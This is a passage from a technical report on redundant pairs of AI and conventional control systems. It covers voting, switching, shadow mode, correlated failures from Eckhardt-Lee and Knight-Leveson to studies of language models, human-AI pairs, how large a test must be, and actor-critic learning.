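Voting produces no majority when three systems give three different answers. At least two of the answers are wrong, and Boiten suggests reporting an error instead of quietly picking one. Voting in stages can also reverse the result. If nine systems vote in groups of three, and one group votes 1, 1, 1 while the other two each vote 1, 2, 2, then 2 wins by two groups to one, although five of the nine systems voted for 1.

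Bozzano and colleagues tested their three-sensor rule on a simulated change of altitude. With single sensors and moderate noise, the aircraft failed to settle within 5% of its commanded vertical speed in the required 10 seconds. With three sensors for each quantity, one of them noisy, it met all four of the autopilot's requirements. The rule does not handle two faulty sensors. If both drift at the same rate, their readings agree, so the software takes their midpoint and ignores the healthy sensor.

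All these figures depend on the systems failing independently. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two checking programs for a satellite catalogue shared a set of constants and so could never disagree about a status code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) offers a way to measure how much of the possible gain voting delivers. If three programs are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote would be right 97.2% of the time, so voting could add at most 7.2 percentage points. If the vote reaches 93%, it has added 3 points, or about 42% of the possible gain.

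The table also assumes that the comparator makes no errors. Suppose instead that a language model compares the outputs, while the two systems' error rates stay the same. Suppose also that the model overlooks 10% of real differences and reports a difference in 3% of matching answers. If the software acts on the AI system's answer whenever the model finds no difference, wrong answers rise from 2 to about 12, and stops rise from 296 to about 557. Boiten warns that a complicated method of combining outputs can defeat its own purpose, because the method itself may fail.

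### Running the AI system without connecting it

Before an AI system controls anything, engineers can run it on live inputs and only log its outputs. This is often called *shadow mode*. The conventional system keeps control, so the crossing still has 200 errors per 10,000 cases.

Comparing the two outputs helps people find errors. They can examine the 296 pictures on which the systems disagreed instead of all 10,000, and they will find the 98 errors that only the AI system made and the 198 that only the conventional system made. They will miss the 2 joint errors, so they will put the AI system's error rate at 0.98% instead of 1%. That difference is small here, but it could be large if the systems often made errors on the same pictures. Checking a random sample of the pictures on which the systems agreed would help to reveal these joint errors.

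Shadow mode is less informative for a controller whose actions change what happens next. If the conventional controller gives 40 seconds of green and the AI controller's output is 48, the log contains both numbers but not the queue that 48 seconds would have produced. The next decision also starts from a queue left by the conventional controller. The AI controller might handle those queues well and still let the queues that result from its own decisions grow over an hour. An artificial system in Wang's sense could estimate some of these missing queues by simulating the road under the AI controller's plan.

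### Averaging, weighting and switching

Numerical outputs can be combined in ways that yes/no answers can't. The simplest way is to average them, so that 40 and 48 seconds become 44. If two controllers make independent errors of the same typical size, with no bias in either direction, averaging makes the typical error about 30% smaller. But averaging is dangerous when a bad answer lies between two good ones. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average would send the vehicle straight into it. And if one output is badly wrong, the average still contains half of its error.

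Engineers can instead follow the AI controller within limits. If its output may differ from the conventional controller's 40 seconds by at most 5 seconds, engineers use 45 seconds instead of the AI controller's 48. This limits both the harm a bad output can do and the improvement a good one can bring.

Another option is to weight the two outputs unequally. *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (2024) distinguishes fixed weights from adaptive ones. In residual reinforcement learning, a common method with fixed weights, the AI system learns a correction that is added to the output of an unchanged conventional controller. With adaptive weights, the AI controller's share depends on how confident it is. The paper's method estimates that confidence from a group of critics, which are networks that each predict how good an action is.

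In *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (2023), an AI controller works alongside a PID controller until the two are synchronised, then takes over while the PID output falls to zero. If a disturbance leaves an error that the AI controller doesn't remove, the PID controller comes back to supply the remaining correction.

*Adviser-Actor-Critic* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) connects a conventional PID controller and an AI controller in series. If a robot arm driven by the AI controller keeps stopping 2 mm short, the PID "adviser" gives it a false target slightly beyond the real one. The two controllers are not a same-task pair, because only the AI controller outputs an action and there is no second action to compare it with.

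Switching by operating region relies on knowing where each system is weak. Suppose fog covers the crossing in 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, and 73 of the AI system's 100 errors occur in fog. The conventional system is wrong 2% of the time in any weather. If the conventional system decides in fog and the AI system decides in all other cases, the total is 20 + 27 = 47 errors, with no stops. This is less than half the AI system's errors when it decides every case, and it doesn't require comparing the two answers, but it depends on detecting fog correctly.

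Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, built such a detector for a simulated particle accelerator. Their AI controller sets 22 magnets at once and works quickly on beams like those in its training. Their conventional method, extremum seeking, keeps adjusting the magnets in whichever direction improves the beam. It is slower but copes better with changed conditions. Another neural network, trained on 680,000 simulated beam profiles, compresses each profile from 16,000 numbers to three. For normal beams these three numbers lie close to zero, so their distance from zero, squared as

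d² = z₁² + z₂² + z₃²

indicates how unfamiliar a beam is. When d² exceeds a threshold τ, the software switches from the AI controller to extremum seeking.

The researchers then moved one magnet by up to a metre. Normal profiles mostly scored about 2 to 4, and profiles from a badly displaced magnet about 5 to 6. The gap is narrow, so the choice of τ matters. If τ is too low, the system gives up the AI controller's speed too early, and if it is too high, the AI controller stays in charge while the beam deteriorates. The experiment tested the warning signal but not how well the beam behaves when the signal controls the switch. The two controllers are also not separate, because extremum seeking starts its search from the magnet settings the AI controller recommended. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues apply a stricter design to autonomous robots and vehicles in *The use of the Simplex architecture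 to enhance safety*, in which a monitor hands control to a trusted fallback.

### The 2021 benchmark of combined controllers

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2021) compared AI and conventional controllers, alone and combined, on nine simulated systems. Three were driving aids (cruise control, lane keeping and parking). The others were a chemical reactor, a rocket landing, an engine's fuel control, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a water tank. Each system came with a conventional controller, and the researchers trained AI controllers for it by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a neural network).

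They ran every controller on 100 random inputs and used five measures:

- *Hard safety*: the system never breaks a fixed limit, such as the minimum distance to the car ahead.
- *Soft safety*: how far the output strays from its target, on average and at worst.
- *Steady state*: how much of the time the system stays settled.
- *Resilience*: how often it recovers quickly from a disturbance.
- *Liveness*: whether it does its job at all, since a car that never moves is safe but useless.

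For every system, at least one controller never broke the hard safety limit in those runs. Random inputs were evidently too easy, so the researchers also searched for inputs that cause failure, a method called *falsification*. A search program tries an input, such as a pattern of braking by the car ahead, measures how close the system comes to breaking its limit, and alters the input to bring the system closer. The researchers ran four search methods 30 times each, for 120 attempts against each controller, with up to 300 simulations per attempt.

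Neither kind of controller was better on every task. In the steam condenser, every search broke the conventional controller at the first simulation, and none broke an AI controller. In parking, every search broke both AI controllers at the first simulation, and none broke the conventional one.

The researchers then combined controllers in four of the systems. They averaged the outputs, picked one output at random every 0.1 seconds or every second, or switched according to a hand-written rule based on the system's state. In the water tank they combined two AI controllers because the conventional one had done badly, so only three systems mixed AI and conventional control. The table gives the number of attempts, out of 120, that found an unsafe run.

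| Controller | Cruise control | Fuel control | Chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional alone | 21 | 20 | 118 |
| Best AI controller alone | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Random choice every 0.1 s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice every 1 s | 5 | 59 | 90 |
| Switch by state | 13 | 0 | 25 |

Most of the combinations were harder to break than the conventional controller, but none was harder to break than the best AI controller alone. Song and colleagues conclude that switching by state beat the other combinations in most cases. These counts don't support that, since switching did no better than averaging in fuel control and worse in the other two systems. Its advantage was in measures such as average error. In cruise control, the conventional controller kept closer to the set speed than the AI controllers did, according to the group's page of detailed results, *RQ1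 Performance*. The switching rule used the conventional controller when the car ahead was close and a collision was most likely, which probably explains the 13.

The two random rules differ only in how long each choice lasts. At 0.1 seconds the car or reactor hardly has time to respond to one choice before the next, so the result is close to an average. At one second, an unsuitable controller has time to do damage.

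The counts measure how easily a search finds a failure, not how often failures would happen in use. The AI controllers also date from 2021. But the main limitation for a same-task pair is that no combination in the benchmark responds when the two outputs disagree. Averaging and random choice treat a large difference between the outputs like a small one, and the switching rule depends on the state of the system. The benchmark therefore tested ways of mixing two controllers, but not stopping, asking a person or voting.

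### Later experiments

The same group later studied larger teams of controllers in *SIEGE*, published in 2023. The accompanying page, *Ensemble Strategies*, explains that all the members are AI controllers, trained with different algorithms and rewards so that they behave differently. To vote on numerical outputs, the software groups similar actions and averages the outputs in the largest group. Other rules predict how well each action would meet the safety requirements and choose the best. The most successful method used a coordinator, another AI agent that learns which member's output to use and receives a large penalty for any violation. It beat the other rules on the main requirements in all five systems tested. Because the coordinator is also learned, testing it raises the same problems as testing the controllers it chooses between.

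Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead used the AI system only during design. Their simulated plant has three controls. With two fixed at neutral, a PID controller operating the third scored −291.56 (closer to zero is better). They trained an AI controller for all three controls 50 times, and the runs either solved the task or failed badly. The best run scored −204.92. They then fixed the two remaining controls at the values this AI controller had found and retuned the PID controller, which scored −203.46.

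The AI system contributed two numbers, −1 and +1, the ends of the allowed range. An engineer who tried the four extreme combinations would have found them without AI, so the experiment is weak evidence for AI as a discovery tool, though a plant with less obvious settings might provide stronger evidence. Only the PID controller runs during operation, which avoids the AI controller's unreliability but leaves the PID controller's output unchecked.

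A pair that runs both systems has to enforce limits on whichever output it uses. Conventional designs usually do this with explicit blocks, such as one that caps a motor's current. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, examined 62 controller models, half of them AI-enabled. They found that these blocks are largely absent from the AI-enabled models, although the 13 practitioners they surveyed expected to find them. Developers instead discourage unsafe outputs during training, which doesn't guarantee safe outputs for new inputs. An engineer building a pair can apply the limit after the rule that chooses between the outputs, so that a traffic light, for example, keeps its minimum green time for pedestrians whichever controller sets it.

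## How often both systems fail together

When both systems give the same wrong answer, the comparator finds no difference and the arbitration rule never applies. A pair's value therefore depends on how rarely both systems fail on the same case.

### The formula for joint failure

Let X₁ be 1 when the AI system is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let X₂ do the same for the conventional system. Their averages are the error rates p₁ and p₂, and the average of the product X₁X₂ is the probability that both are wrong. If the systems fail independently, that probability is p₁p₂. With the crossing's error rates of 1% and 2%, it is 0.02%.

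Otherwise the true probability differs from p₁p₂ by the *covariance* of X₁ and X₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and rises as more failures coincide. Rearranged, this gives

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

At the crossing, the square root is about 0.0139. A correlation of 0.1, which many fields would call weak, therefore raises the chance that both systems fail from 0.02% to about 0.16%.

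| Correlation ρ | Both wrong, per 10,000 cases | Chance that the conventional system is wrong when the AI system is wrong | Disagreements, per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 296 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 3.4% | 293 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 16% | 268 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 44% | 212 |
| 0.7 | 99.5 | 99.5% | 101 |

As the correlation rises, the systems disagree less often, so a pair whose errors coincide stops the traffic less often and looks better in daily use. The last row is close to the worst possible case, since both systems cannot be wrong together more often than the AI system is wrong. A negative correlation would help little. If the two systems never failed together, ρ would be about −0.014, and the pair would avoid only the 2 errors that remain when their failures are independent.

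Correlation between failures matters even when both systems are very reliable. If both fail with the same small probability p, the probability that they fail together is approximately p² + ρp. With p at 1 in 10,000, the joint failure rate is 1 in 100 million if the failures are independent, but about 1 in 100,000 if their correlation is 0.1. At that correlation, the pair fails about a tenth as often as either system alone, however small p is.

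### Where the dependence comes from

Some dependence comes from things the systems share. If the camera's lens is dirty in 10 of the 10,000 pictures and both systems then miss the pedestrian, those 10 joint failures outnumber the 2 that independence predicts. A shared specification can also cause joint failures. If it doesn't mention cyclists who stop halfway across, the programmers of the conventional system and the people who label the AI system's training pictures may both treat those cases as "clear". The AI system can also learn the conventional system's errors if that system supplies its training labels, and mutual training carries the same risk. Engineers can reduce this dependence with a second camera, a better specification or separate labels.

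Both systems have more trouble with cases that are hard for any method. In the earlier example, the AI system was wrong in 7.3% of the 1,000 foggy pictures and 0.3% of the other 9,000. Suppose that the two systems fail independently within each kind of weather. In every row of the next table, the conventional system makes 200 errors, and only the split between foggy and other pictures changes.

| Conventional system's error rate in fog | In clear weather | Both wrong, per 10,000 cases |
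|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2.0 |
| 11% | 1% | 8.3 |
| 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.7 |

Joint failures quadruple when fog is hard for both systems, even though neither system's errors influence the other's. The correlation between the two systems' failures is only 0.045.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, turned this effect into a general result. They imagined drawing programmers at random from a large population and having each write the same program separately. Let θ(x) be the share of that population whose program would fail on input x, so that θ measures how hard the input is. Two programmers drawn independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that arrive in use, the probability is

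P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero if every input that occurs is equally hard and positive otherwise. When it is positive, the failures of independently written programs are not independent, because if one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, which makes the other more likely to fail too.

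The variance can account for most of the joint failure rate. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. One arrives 99% of the time and never causes a failure. The other four share the remaining 1% and cause 10%, 60%, 70% and 30% of the programs a team might write to fail. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. Adding the second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures.

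Voting can increase the chance of failure on hard inputs. If 70% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs fails with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%.

### Systems built by different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two programs to come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The result becomes

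P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, as in the last row of the fog table. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the result to redundant hardware, with the operating environment in place of the input. Two identical pumps that are both more likely to fail in hot weather will fail together more often than the product of their average failure rates, while two pumps of different designs may not.

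The best theoretical reason for pairing an AI system with a conventional one instead of another AI system is that their hard cases should overlap less. A hand-written rule and a network trained on examples differ more than two programs written by similarly trained people.

However, the theory does not show that the overlap is small. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that negative covariance may be little more than a mathematical curiosity, because nobody could justify assuming it in a real application. They also warn that a very different method may be a poor one. If two AI systems are each wrong in 1% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they fail together in about 0.31% of cases. Replacing one of them with a conventional system that fails independently but is wrong in 40% of cases raises that to 0.4%.

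All these results are also averages over the programs that might have been written. The pair an engineer actually builds may be better or worse than average, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known measurement comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students write the same program separately, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and was counted as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

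The students received the same specification and 15 worked examples, and agreed not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

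Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 127 such cases, a tenth as many, and the gap is about 100 standard deviations. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, though their authors might be expected to share fewer mistakes than students at the same university. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together on 325 cases, where chance would give about 2.

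About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer keeps only a few digits. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0° and forgot 180°. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification, which had been through an earlier experiment.

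Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method of voting between separately written programs, disputed the findings for years, as did three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics complained that the programming had been casual and that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs first, that the 200 cases were only an entry check, and that no experiment from Avizienis's group with published failure rates had produced better programs. The critics also pointed to their own study of six flight control programs, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But counting identical faults doesn't measure joint failure, since two different faults can cause failures on the same input. That study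 also hadn't tested independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later analysed 20 other programs in the same way as Knight and Leveson and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. At the crossing, where red is safe, two different wrong answers are much less dangerous than two matching ones, because the comparator detects the mismatch. In flight, where the system must produce an answer, Knight and Leveson's definition is right. The distinction didn't affect their results, which were identical when they voted on each of the 241 outputs separately.

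None of the criticisms explains a tenfold excess of joint failures. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small program, and they did not conclude that redundancy is useless. On average, majority votes among three of their programs failed on 0.004% of cases, compared with 0.07% for single programs. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

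### How far the errors of AI models coincide

In 2026 researchers repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* describes 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, all working from the 1986 specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million cases, two or more of the 48 programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

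That is an excess of 3.7 times, compared with ten times for the students, but it doesn't show that the agents were more independent, because the ratio also depends on how the failures are spread among the programs. Voting helped the agents less. It cut the average number of failures by a factor of three, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, whereas the students' programs improved by a factor of about 17. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, and all the failures came from the rest, whose members shared bugs. The researchers traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had said was not to blame.

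A broader test had similar results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and that share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Mixing models helped much more than mixing programming languages or prompts.

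Even different models may make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors coincide more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between models that are individually more accurate. The two best models available may therefore have errors that overlap more than those of most pairs. Pan and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments with agents built on a single model, which failed together so often that multiplying their reliabilities gave a false result.

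For a comparator, it also matters whether the wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separately measures how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes the shortfall to shared errors, but part of it probably arises because the vote gives the weakest model as much weight as the best.

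The largest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated probabilities for 568 questions, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. For human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3, though those figures come from other research. Surprising outcomes account for part of any such correlation because they make everybody wrong in the same direction. These are also correlations between the sizes of errors, so they cannot replace ρ in the formula for joint failure. Still, the gap suggests that consulting several models adds less than consulting several people.

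All of these measurements compare AI systems with other AI systems. In Song and colleagues' benchmark, AI and conventional controllers were weak on different tasks, but the researchers did not count how often both failed on the same input, which the formula requires.

### Pairing an AI system with a person

There is more evidence on AI systems paired with people, who count as the conventional system when they follow an established procedure. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that safety tests should measure the joint reliability of such a pair instead of scoring the AI system alone. Radpour is responding to a benchmark for spotting laboratory hazards, whose creators judged current models unsafe to deploy because none got more than 70% right. Radpour replies that laboratories already rely on people who get tired, overlook things while concentrating, and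 grow used to risks. An AI system doesn't tire, so it could catch hazards that people miss.

Radpour's figures come from multiplying the two error rates. A researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI system that spots 70% would together miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. With a tired researcher who spots only half, the pair would miss 15%. The calculation assumes that the two miss hazards independently and that the researcher acts on every warning. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for the rested researcher, who misses 20% of hazards without help.

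| Assumption | Hazards that the pair misses |
|---|---|
| Independent misses, every warning heeded | 6% |
| Misses have a correlation of 0.3 | 11.5% |
| Researcher acts on only 60% of the warnings | 11.6% |
| Researcher spots only 50% of the hazards that the AI system misses | 15% |

The pair beats the lone researcher in every row, so the central claim holds even without full independence, because the error rates are high. A correlation of 0.3 roughly doubles the predicted joint misses at error rates of 20% and 30%, but it multiplies them by 22 at the crossing's rates of 1% and 2%.

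The last row is the most worrying because a researcher who has come to rely on the AI system may look less carefully when it gives no warning. If that researcher spots only a third of the hazards that the AI system misses, the pair misses 20%, and pairing them no longer helps. Radpour says the most dangerous errors are those that coincide through uncritical deference, but expects errors to stay largely uncorrelated when the AI system only advises or audits. The lack of a warning from an adviser can also reassure a researcher, so this expectation needs to be tested.

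One study that Radpour cites allows a rough check of whether doctors and AI err independently. AI support cut the doctors' diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. If the advice caused no new errors, about 55% of the doctors' original errors remained. If the AI's errors were independent of the doctors' and the doctors always took its correct advice, the AI would have to be wrong in about 55% of cases to leave that many. It is more likely that the errors overlapped or that the doctors ignored some good advice.

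*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) takes as a baseline, which may not hold in practice, that human and AI errors are independent once the true state of the case is fixed, for instance whether the patient has the disease. Eckhardt and Lee's result shows why this is optimistic, because some patients with the disease are harder to diagnose than others. Campagner and colleagues then analysed seven clinical case studies to find when the pair is more accurate than both of its members. This depends on each being able to catch the other's errors. A much stronger AI system could prevent the gain in accuracy because people stopped correcting the system, which the researchers call a "dominance trap". Some bias towards accepting the AI system's answer did not prevent the gain, as long as the two made their errors on different cases.

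### How many cases a test needs

Showing that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p failure-free trials, and the same rule applies to joint failures. Showing that the crossing's joint failure rate is below 0.02% would take about 15,000 cases without a joint failure, or about 16 days at one decision every 90 seconds.

The pair would probably not pass that test even if the two systems failed independently. At a true joint failure rate of 0.02%, 15,000 cases produce three joint failures on average, and the chance of none is only 5%. With three joint failures, the engineers could claim only that the rate is below about 0.05%. They could still rule out a correlation of 0.1, which would produce about 24 joint failures.

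Someone also has to determine the right answer in all 15,000 cases, including the 97% or so on which the systems agree, because the joint failures are among those. Knight and Leveson describe a once-common argument that testers could skip this step by running two programs on many cases and accepting as correct any output on which they agreed. That method counts every matching joint failure as a success. A human checker who mislabels one picture in a thousand will add about 15 false joint failures to the results, so each apparent joint failure needs a second check.

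The test cases must also resemble those the systems meet in use. Sixteen days in June may contain no fog. Engineers can collect foggy pictures on purpose, measure each system's error rate on them, and weight the results by how often fog occurs. This takes fewer cases because it relies on each system's separate errors, which are far more common than joint ones. But it misses whatever varies within the fog, such as its thickness, so it will often underestimate joint failure.

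For very reliable systems, the number of trials needed becomes impractical. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free trials, and they report that the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain completed such a test. If an AI system and a conventional system both passed this test and failed independently, they would fail together at most once in 100 million trials. Without independence, we can conclude only that they fail together at most once in 10,000 trials, since every failure might be shared. If each system fails once in 10,000 trials, even a correlation of 0.001 between their failures would raise the joint rate to about 1 in 9 million.

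Showing the joint failure rate directly would take about 460 million failure-free trials, and showing that the correlation between failures is small enough would take a test of similar size. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the reliability life-critical systems need, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

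## How each system can correct and train the other

When the two systems give different yes/no answers, one is wrong, and once engineers know which, they can correct that system. Reinforcement learning has a standard method, *actor-critic learning*, in which one component judges another and both improve from the same signal. The two components are normally parts of one AI program, so the method needs some adapting for a same-task pair.

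### How an actor learns from a critic

The *actor* chooses what to do, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from each state. Sarkar (2018), in *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI*, sets out the usual algorithm. After each action, the program receives a reward r and computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. V(s) is the critic's estimate of all the future reward from s, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After the action, the critic has a better-informed estimate, r + γV(s′), because it includes one real reward, r. The difference δ is this new estimate minus V(s), so it is positive if the result was better than the critic's first estimate.

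Take the junction from earlier, where 20 cars arrive in each 90-second cycle and one car leaves every two seconds of green. Let the state be the queue at the end of a cycle, the reward minus the number of cars in it, and γ 0.9. The critic currently values a queue of 10 at −60 and a queue of 6 at −40. With 10 cars waiting, the actor gives 48 seconds of green, so 24 cars leave and 6 remain:

δ = −6 + 0.9 × (−40) − (−60) = 18

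If the actor had given 40 seconds, the queue would have stayed at 10 and δ would have been −10 − 54 + 60 = −4.

Both parts then update from the same δ. The critic adds a fraction β of it to its old estimate, so with β = 0.1 the value of a queue of 10 rises from −60 to −58.2. The actor makes the action it has just taken more likely if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative. If it had been choosing between 40 and 48 seconds with equal probability, one update with a step size of 0.05 would raise the chance of 48 seconds from 50% to about 71%. (A real reward would also count the cross street's queue, or the actor would learn to keep this road's light green all day.)

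Only the reward, r, comes from the road. The other two terms are the critic's estimates, so only the reward can correct the critic's mistakes.

### Giving the roles to a same-task pair

If the AI system acts and the conventional system evaluates its actions, the conventional controller outputs a green time, but δ requires a value. Engineers can get that value from the model behind the controller. The queue equation predicts 6 cars after 48 seconds of green and 10 after 40, and a formula can turn those predictions into scores. This critic can give a high score to an action the conventional controller would not have chosen, whereas scoring the AI system by how close its green time is to the conventional one would only teach it to copy. But the scores are only as good as the equation, so 48 seconds would keep scoring well while a blocked exit kept the queue growing.

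The reverse arrangement is simpler. An AI critic can learn V from the queues the conventional controller produces, and a run of negative δ values shows where that controller does worse than usual. But a hand-written controller has no probabilities to adjust, so a person or a separate tuning program has to change it.

The two systems could swap these roles depending on the task, operating region or record of success. For example, the AI system could set ordinary green times while the conventional system judges them, and they could swap when an ambulance needs priority. At the crossing, the conventional system could act in fog and the AI system in clear weather.

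Swapping the two systems according to their records requires enough evidence to tell which is better. At the crossing, the AI system is right in about 67% of disagreements, so after about 21 disagreements it has a 95% chance of having been right more often than the other system. At 28 disagreements a day, that takes about 18 hours. A rule that looked only at the last hour would often put the wrong system in charge, because an hour contains about one disagreement, and the worse system is right in a third of them.

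Controllers pose a further problem because only the acting system has a record. The critic's values also depend on which system is acting, since V(s) estimates the future reward if the *present* actor stays in control. When the conventional controller takes over from the AI system, the critic's values still reflect the AI system's behaviour, and until the critic relearns them, its δ is a poor guide for the new actor.

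### What each system can learn, and who knows the answer

Learning is simpler at the crossing because one decision has no effect on the next picture. The engineers need only the correct answer for each picture. At 296 disagreements in 10,000 cases, they have about 28 pictures a day to label, which one person can do in a few minutes.

The AI system's developers can add the labelled pictures to its training data. The 98 that it got wrong are the most useful. The conventional system's programmers can look for a pattern in the 198 that their system got wrong. If 100 of them show shadows, the programmers might add a rule that ignores an even darkening of the road surface. They must also test the new rule on pictures where the two systems agreed. If the rule makes the conventional system get 1% of the 9,702 pictures that both systems had right wrong, it adds 97 errors, almost as many as the 100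 it could remove.

Adaptive controllers already retune themselves while they run. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) compares adaptive control with actor-critic learning because both deal with systems whose behaviour is not fully known. Engineers derive an adaptive controller's update rule from a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and must decrease whenever the system is away from it. The method assumes that some setting of the parameters would make the controller behave exactly as intended. Reinforcement learning researchers make much the same assumption when they suppose that the program can represent the best policy.

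An AI system could suggest parameters for such a controller without replacing it. In the tank example, the error is multiplied by 1 − bK every minute. If b never exceeds 2.5, the error shrinks every minute for any K above 0 and below 0.8. Engineers who know this limit on b could let the AI system choose any K in that range, even a new one every minute, and the tank would remain stable. The software would ignore any suggestion outside the range.

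When the two systems disagree, the right answer has to come from outside the pair. At the junction, detectors provide it by counting the queue. At the crossing, a person or a second sensor has to provide it. For some tasks, a physical limit or an exact calculation can show which system is right, which is cheaper than using a person but catches only some of the possible errors.

### Parallel control and parallel learning

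Wang's circle has produced some formal work on systems that correct each other. The most mathematical branch of this work is *parallel control*. Wang also used that name in 2013 for the broader idea of controlling a plant with the help of an artificial system.

An ordinary feedback controller computes its control signal u from the state x. Wei, Li and Wang (2020), in *Parallel Control for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, proposed a law that takes both x and u as inputs. The controller then determines how fast u changes:

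u̇ = F·x + G·u

where u̇ is the rate of change of u, and F and G are numbers (or matrices) that the engineer chooses.

For example, let x be a deviation that grows by itself and u the control signal, so that ẋ = x + u. The ordinary controller u = −2x makes the deviation die away, because then ẋ = −x. But if a disturbance suddenly pushes x to 1, u jumps to −2. If instead u̇ = −4x − 3u, the control signal starts at 0, changes smoothly and never falls below about −1.5. The response is slower, since x first grows to about 1.2 before it falls.

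Wei and colleagues worked out how their law relates to traditional feedback, analysed its properties for systems that the control signal can steer fully or only in part, and tested it in numerical simulations. Under this law, the control signal has its own equation and develops beside the plant. This is "parallel" in a much narrower sense than a simulated city beside a real one. The idea is partly familiar, because the running sum in a PID controller changes at a rate that depends on the present error. In *Parallel control and digital twins* (2020), Wang gave equations for a class of parallel control systems that have high-precision digital twins, again by modelling a time derivative.

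A group at Beihang University came closer to comparing an artificial system with an actual one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *An Integral Sliding-Mode Parallel Control Approach for General Nonlinear Systems*, divide the possible states of a complicated system into regions and use a simple linear model in each. For one control signal, their law is roughly

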